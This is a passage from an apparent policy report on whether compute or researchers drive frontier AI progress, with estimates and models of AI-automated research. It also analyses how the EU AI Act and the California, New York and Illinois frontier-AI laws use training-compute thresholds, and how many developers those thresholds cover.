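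Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs responded to prices. A lab that wants the most research for its money will buy more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The formula predicts that

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

so σ is the slope of that line. They collected 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The slope was 2.58, which means that people and chips replace each other easily.

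They then replaced raw compute in the formula with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

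The results differ because FLOPs became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while experiments close to the size of frontier models became more expensive because those models grew so fast. Labs bought far more FLOPs per researcher, which is consistent with compute replacing researchers' work. But they also kept shifting their budgets towards compute as the price of near-frontier experiments rose faster than wages, as if they could not do without those experiments.

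The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be for a lab to learn something useful from it. If tests on small models are reliable, the higher estimate is closer to the truth. Small tests do have value, since Meta used a series of small models to design the recipe behind Muse Spark, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that they can miss the most important inventions.

The data cannot settle whether better algorithms can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and the same Wu estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for research as for training that year. A wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant over time. But a constant ratio also means that each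 lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and the experiments version of the model is supposed to measure the effect of that number. Training compute also appears on both sides of that version's regression, so its near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) is weak evidence for the model.

The higher estimate, 2.58, is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements, with a different calculation of compute prices. The paper describes the results as similar in all its checks, but 0.89 and 2.58 have opposite implications for a lab with few chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly give some teams more staff and others more compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

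### When chips supply the researchers

Whitfill and Wu's data come from a period when humans did almost all research. A lab with few chips could still hire good people, as DeepSeek did. Hiring good people helps such a lab less as AI systems do more of the research, because running those systems takes compute.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's current compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of its R&D work without close human supervision in March 2026 and 26% by August. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*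 that OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human research staff. An agent and a person may not get the same amount done in a workday, so this figure is a better measure of how much compute OpenAI uses for agents than of how much research they produce.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics that much of this literature uses. AI labour is L = C × A, where C is the compute devoted to research and A is how efficiently the AI uses it. Putting this into a standard equation for the growth of ideas gives

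rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Here δ is a constant, λ (at most 1) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas. If two labs have equally good methods, the one with ten times the compute progresses 10^λ times as fast, which is ten times if λ is 1 and about three times if λ is 0.5. Ord adds that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, making it more likely that one developer wins outright.

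The dispute over the elasticity matters much less to a compute-poor lab if AI systems do the research. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, a lab with a tenth of the chips for experiments and a tenth of the AI systems doing research does a tenth of the research, whatever the elasticity (σ) is. Its human staff can still help, and it can pay to use a stronger lab's released models. But the leader can keep its best model to itself, and the price of using a released model includes the cost of the leader's compute.

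Some direct evidence suggests that more compute improves the quality of AI research as well as the amount. *TasteVal* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.0 plan AI experiments and measured how efficiently it used compute with a score called a compute multiplier. The multiplier rose as the model spent more tokens on thinking. The most expensive set-up was 1.38 times as efficient as the model's ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more in total. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra spending might not have improved efficiency.

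Theorists disagree about whether AI progress that speeds up AI research could sustain itself without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, since both have grown about threefold a year. They estimate that adding a point to the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about a 15% rise in efficiency, so each point must make research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating on its own. From engineers' reports, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by roughly 9% since coding agents came into use, and that this figure is rising.

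*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that for AI progress to become self-sustaining, AI has to do a growing share of research tasks and more work per unit of compute. The share seems to be rising fast enough. Efficiency is the likelier obstacle, with an estimated return of 1.07 against a required 1, and a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the process first. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on that question, and conclude that software alone probably cannot produce a self-sustaining acceleration if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

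A study described by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) finds that the advantage of very large training budgets eventually becomes small, because each extra FLOP adds less and everyone benefits from improvements in hardware and algorithms. The argument assumes that better algorithms help small and large developers alike, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. It also assumes that leading labs share what they find.

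How far compute-rich labs pull ahead depends heavily on how much other labs learn from them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries and calculates that a follower that learns nothing from the leader can stay six months behind only if it has the research capacity the leader had six months ago. That is 71% of the leader's present capacity, which requires half the leader's present compute if capacity grows with the square root of compute.

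The same reasoning gives a lag for a lab with a tenth of the compute. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, it had a tenth of its present amount

ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66 years

ago, or about 20 months. A follower that had to discover everything itself would therefore trail by about 20 months. With the same methods as the leader it would trail by 11 months, and Chinese labs are six to nine months behind in practice. On these rough figures, what followers learn from the leaders is worth about a year. If leading labs come to do most of their research with private models and publish less of it, the lag should drift towards 20 months even if the compute gap stays the same.

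## Compute thresholds in law: how many developers can be overseen

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need special scrutiny. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. Legislators meant these thresholds to identify the few companies at the frontier. Whether they do depends on how closely capability follows compute and how long a fixed threshold stays near the frontier.

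### Why laws count FLOP

A regulator that wants to examine models before release has to know in advance which ones to examine. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long. Benchmark scores are available only after training. Epoch AI, in an essay written jointly with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, adds that auditors can check the compute figure afterwards and compare it across companies.

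A compute threshold also limits how many developers a law covers, because large runs are expensive. An H100 running at a sixth of its specified 8-bit speed, roughly the rate DeepSeek's chips averaged on V3, performs about 330 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 8.4 million chip-hours, which cost about $17 million at $2 an hour, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million. Experiments add to these costs. When European legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the largest known model was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so their threshold of 10^25 FLOP was only a fifth of that. By late 2025 Mistral's cluster of 3,000 Nvidia H200s could have passed the threshold in about four months.

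### The European and American thresholds

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it defines by capability. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

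A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that its model is not among the most advanced. The duties also apply to companies outside the EU that offer models there, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Open-source developers get no exemption for models with systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

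California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

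New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by compute. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced that definition with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois copied both of California's tests but added yearly independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires.

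| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Notable duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for the heavier duties | Safety plan, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same | Registration, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
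| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same | Independent audits | January 2027 (safety plans and audits from January 2028) |

The three states' laws reach well beyond their borders. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard.

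### Which developers the tests catch

The compute estimates earlier in this report show where some well-known models fall relative to the thresholds. The Kimi K3 estimate is the roughest because it is based on assumptions taken from DeepSeek's models.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
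| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | Probably | No |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling (July 2026) | 1.1 × 10^25 before post-training | Yes | No |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) | About 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025) | More than 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

R1 is the model the threshold most clearly missed. It ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index with less than half the compute that triggers the European presumption. The Commission could have designated it for its capabilities, but only after someone noticed them. V4-Pro is a borderline case. Post-training that used 3% as much compute as pretraining would have put it over the threshold, and the uncertainty in the estimate is larger than that.

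The American threshold misses more models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about the same size as K3, scored higher in October 2026 than any Meta model Artificial Analysis had tested. If training K3.1 Pro also took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, none of the three state laws covers it.

The revenue test has had little effect on Chinese labs so far because their known models fall below 10^26 FLOP, but it will matter more if they train larger ones. Training a model of the size that DeepSeek's founder attributes to today's largest models would take about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese startup that trained such a model would be a frontier developer, but it would be exempt from the safety plan and audit requirements if its revenue stayed below $500 million. ByteDance would not be exempt, because the revenue from its apps counts.

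American startups can benefit from the same gap. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion and sells nothing, so it could train a very large model and have to give the states little more than a basic description and incident reports. Grok reportedly brought in less than $1 billion a year, but SpaceXAI can't use the gap because SpaceX's revenue also counts towards the test.

### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

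The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this number from the world's AI compute. They assumed that total compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

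Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, and then projected how many other models would come close to that size.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
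| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

The forecasts roughly agree. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP doubles every year between 2027 and 2030, which gives about 118 at the end of 2028. That is higher than Kumar and Manning's central estimate but within their range.

The forecasts are harder to compare with the models released so far. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Steady growth from 30 to Kumar and Manning's 165 would put the number above 10^25 at about 65 in December 2026. Nobody can confirm that from public information, because the leading labs rarely disclose their training compute. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, and a complete list would be the best check.

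Epoch AI's figure of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by January 2027 looks high. Most runs of that size probably came from the five large American labs. To reach 30, each would have had to release six newly pretrained models since February 2025, or about one every four months. OpenAI may have kept up that pace in 2026, but its pretraining loss suggests that it did not in 2025. After Illinois passed its law, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold, but it gave no source, and some companies may have trained such models without saying so. A total between 10 and 30 seems more likely than 30 or more.

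These counts also understate the number of reports required. Epoch AI counts V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pretraining run, whereas SB 53 requires a new report for every substantially modified version. Anthropic released at least six leading models between February and November 2026, and would have had to file a report for each if all of them were above the threshold.

### Many models, few developers

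A regulator overseeing 200 models might deal with only a few companies. Kumar and Manning's forecast depends on the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest run. At most two developers can train at that scale if the share is 50%, and as many as 20 can if it is 5%. Historical shares mostly ranged from 10% to 50%.

The two researchers expected the field to widen, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers to the frontier. Those examples no longer support that prediction well. Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, Mistral has dropped well behind, and xAI's parent company rented out more than half the chips in its main complex. In Epoch AI's central scenario, only 11 of 162 notable models a year are within a factor of ten of the largest training run's compute by 2030. Its conservative scenario has three.

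In the October 2026 rankings, Anthropic and OpenAI led, followed by Google DeepMind, Moonshot and Meta, 8 to 14 points behind the leader. SpaceXAI and DeepSeek were further back, though DeepSeek's score came from a small model. Zhipu and ByteDance probably belong in the same broad group. That makes nine developers to watch, and the American thresholds clearly cover about five of them. Thinking Machines could be a tenth, though its Inkling scored less than half as high as the leader on the index.

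### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) how the number of capable developers can grow without the leaders losing their lead. Through what they call the access effect, better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching any given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. Through the performance effect, the same improvements let the richest developers get more from their larger budgets, so new capabilities usually appear first at the labs that spend the most.

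Suppose a training run costs $500 million and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Two years later another lab can match the result for about $56 million, and three years later for about $19 million, even if chips get no cheaper. Dozens of companies could then afford it. A lab that still spends $500 million in the third year will have 27 times the effective compute of the original run.

The argument assumes that every developer can use the better methods. Keeping methods private slows the spread of a given capability to developers with less compute, while distillation speeds it up. The leaders' advantage may also matter less than it seems. If a model at some level of capability can help a person build a biological weapon, a second lab that reaches that level a year later creates the same danger, however far ahead the leader has moved.

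Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are far from the frontier and misses more models with capabilities that used to require a run above the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 will take 10^25 by about March 2027. A lab could then build a model as good as Grok 3 without triggering the European presumption.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A regulator looking for unfamiliar capabilities should raise it as the largest training runs grow, while one worried about a known danger should lower it as the compute needed for that danger falls. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

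### What a FLOP count leaves out

Epoch AI's essay gives several reasons why total training compute has become a worse guide to capability. One is that a FLOP spent on reinforcement learning can add far more capability than a FLOP spent on pretraining. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental relative of R1, solved in a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model.

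That result shows a weakness in the European rules for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that alters someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Another company could have turned V3 into a reasoning model with DeepSeek's method and stayed under that limit.

Rules also usually don't count compute spent on other models. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly on the outputs of its larger model, Behemoth. By the rough estimates given earlier, Maverick's own run took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and Behemoth's took 5 × 10^25, so Maverick is either below the European threshold or far above it, depending on whether Behemoth's compute counts. The AI Act does include compute used to generate synthetic data, which made up about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's Phi-4. Rules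 tend to leave out the compute used by models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, which can also be large.

A model's abilities also depend on what people do with it after training. Claude Code makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by giving them access to files and tools. Letting a model work longer on each question can raise its scores a great deal, and neither change adds to training compute.

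Google is one of the companies these laws regulate, so its staff had an interest in criticising the thresholds, but the essay does not recommend abandoning them. It argues that new capabilities will probably keep appearing in the most expensive models, and that a threshold can still identify models that deserve a closer look even if it cannot measure their capabilities. This is a fair defence of the American threshold, which is high enough to cover mostly leading developers, but it works less well for the European one, which many developers can now reach.

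### Ways to repair the thresholds

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models stable. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The European Commission already has to amend its threshold when technology makes that necessary, and California's Department of Technology will have to recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from January 2027.

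A moving threshold has two drawbacks. Developers cannot be sure before they train a model whether it will qualify, because rivals keep the size of their runs secret. It would also favour developers behind the frontier. If the largest runs have grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok 3, as Epoch AI's central scenario assumes, they now take about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of that would be about five times the compute used to train Kimi K3, so the rule would not cover it.

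Rules that apply to companies instead of individual models would avoid arguments about which FLOP to count. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so a company's total spending on research is a better measure of its ability to develop new capabilities than any single model. The American revenue tests also look at the company, but they measure sales instead of research. A test based on R&D compute would cover a company like Safe Superintelligence as soon as it bought enough chips, even if it had no sales.

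Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold depends on them, and CAISI's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests that private tests can reveal weaknesses that public ones miss. But testing is slow, needs skilled staff, and cannot begin until the model exists. The Institute for Progress recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. Regulators could sensibly use a cheap compute test to decide which models to examine and capability tests to decide which duties apply, with random checks on models below the threshold.

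Regulators could also monitor chip use. A run of 10^26 FLOP in three months needs about 39,000 H100s, which few customers rent at once, so a cloud provider could report such orders without seeing the customer's data. This would work best for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their capacity. Google, Meta and SpaceX own their chips and would have to report on themselves. A provider would also struggle to tell a final training run from experiments or from serving users, and a developer could split a run across several providers, much as OpenAI split GPT-4.5's training across clusters. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies already relies on data centres in this way, though its purpose is to limit compute rather than to find models that need testing.

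New York may go beyond compute thresholds and let regulators limit the computing resources developers use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The proposal would also require audits by state-licensed firms. The compute limits would slow frontier development only if compute drives it.

### How many developers there would be to oversee

If compute decided who stays at the frontier, oversight would be fairly simple. Only about five American companies, and perhaps ByteDance, could create new capabilities, and a small office could know each of them well. New York seems to have planned for something like this. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers will share the cost of a new oversight office. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*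 (2026) reports that the office made that hire only in September 2026. The state's attorney general has since set up a separate unit to enforce the law, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The EU has more legal power and more developers to deal with. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But critics in Europe already complain that enforcement is slow and under-resourced, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), and the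 number of models above 10^25 FLOP could more than double by the end of 2028.

The evidence on individual labs fits the view that compute only partly decides who is at the frontier. A few leaders introduce new capabilities, and four or more Chinese developers follow within about a year, several of them with open weights. Watching the leaders would still be worthwhile because it would warn regulators about what the followers will soon be able to do, but the warning would be short. By one estimate, Chinese labs are six to nine months behind, while Illinois will begin requiring audits about 18 months after its governor signed the law. A danger that an auditor found at a leading lab could be in a follower's model before a legislature had time to respond.

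If compute played no part in deciding which labs were at the frontier, a compute threshold would give little protection, because the next important model could come from almost any competent lab. Regulators would have to test models regardless of how much compute they used, and would not know in advance how many developers they had to oversee. DeepSeek's R1 came closest to this case, but the company fell behind within months as the leaders scaled up reinforcement learning.

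Open weights are a problem for oversight even when the law covers the developer. A company can correct, restrict or switch off a model it serves from its own computers, but nobody can do that to copies people have already downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. Its recommendations therefore include finding out which models American organisations are running, which compute thresholds do not help with.
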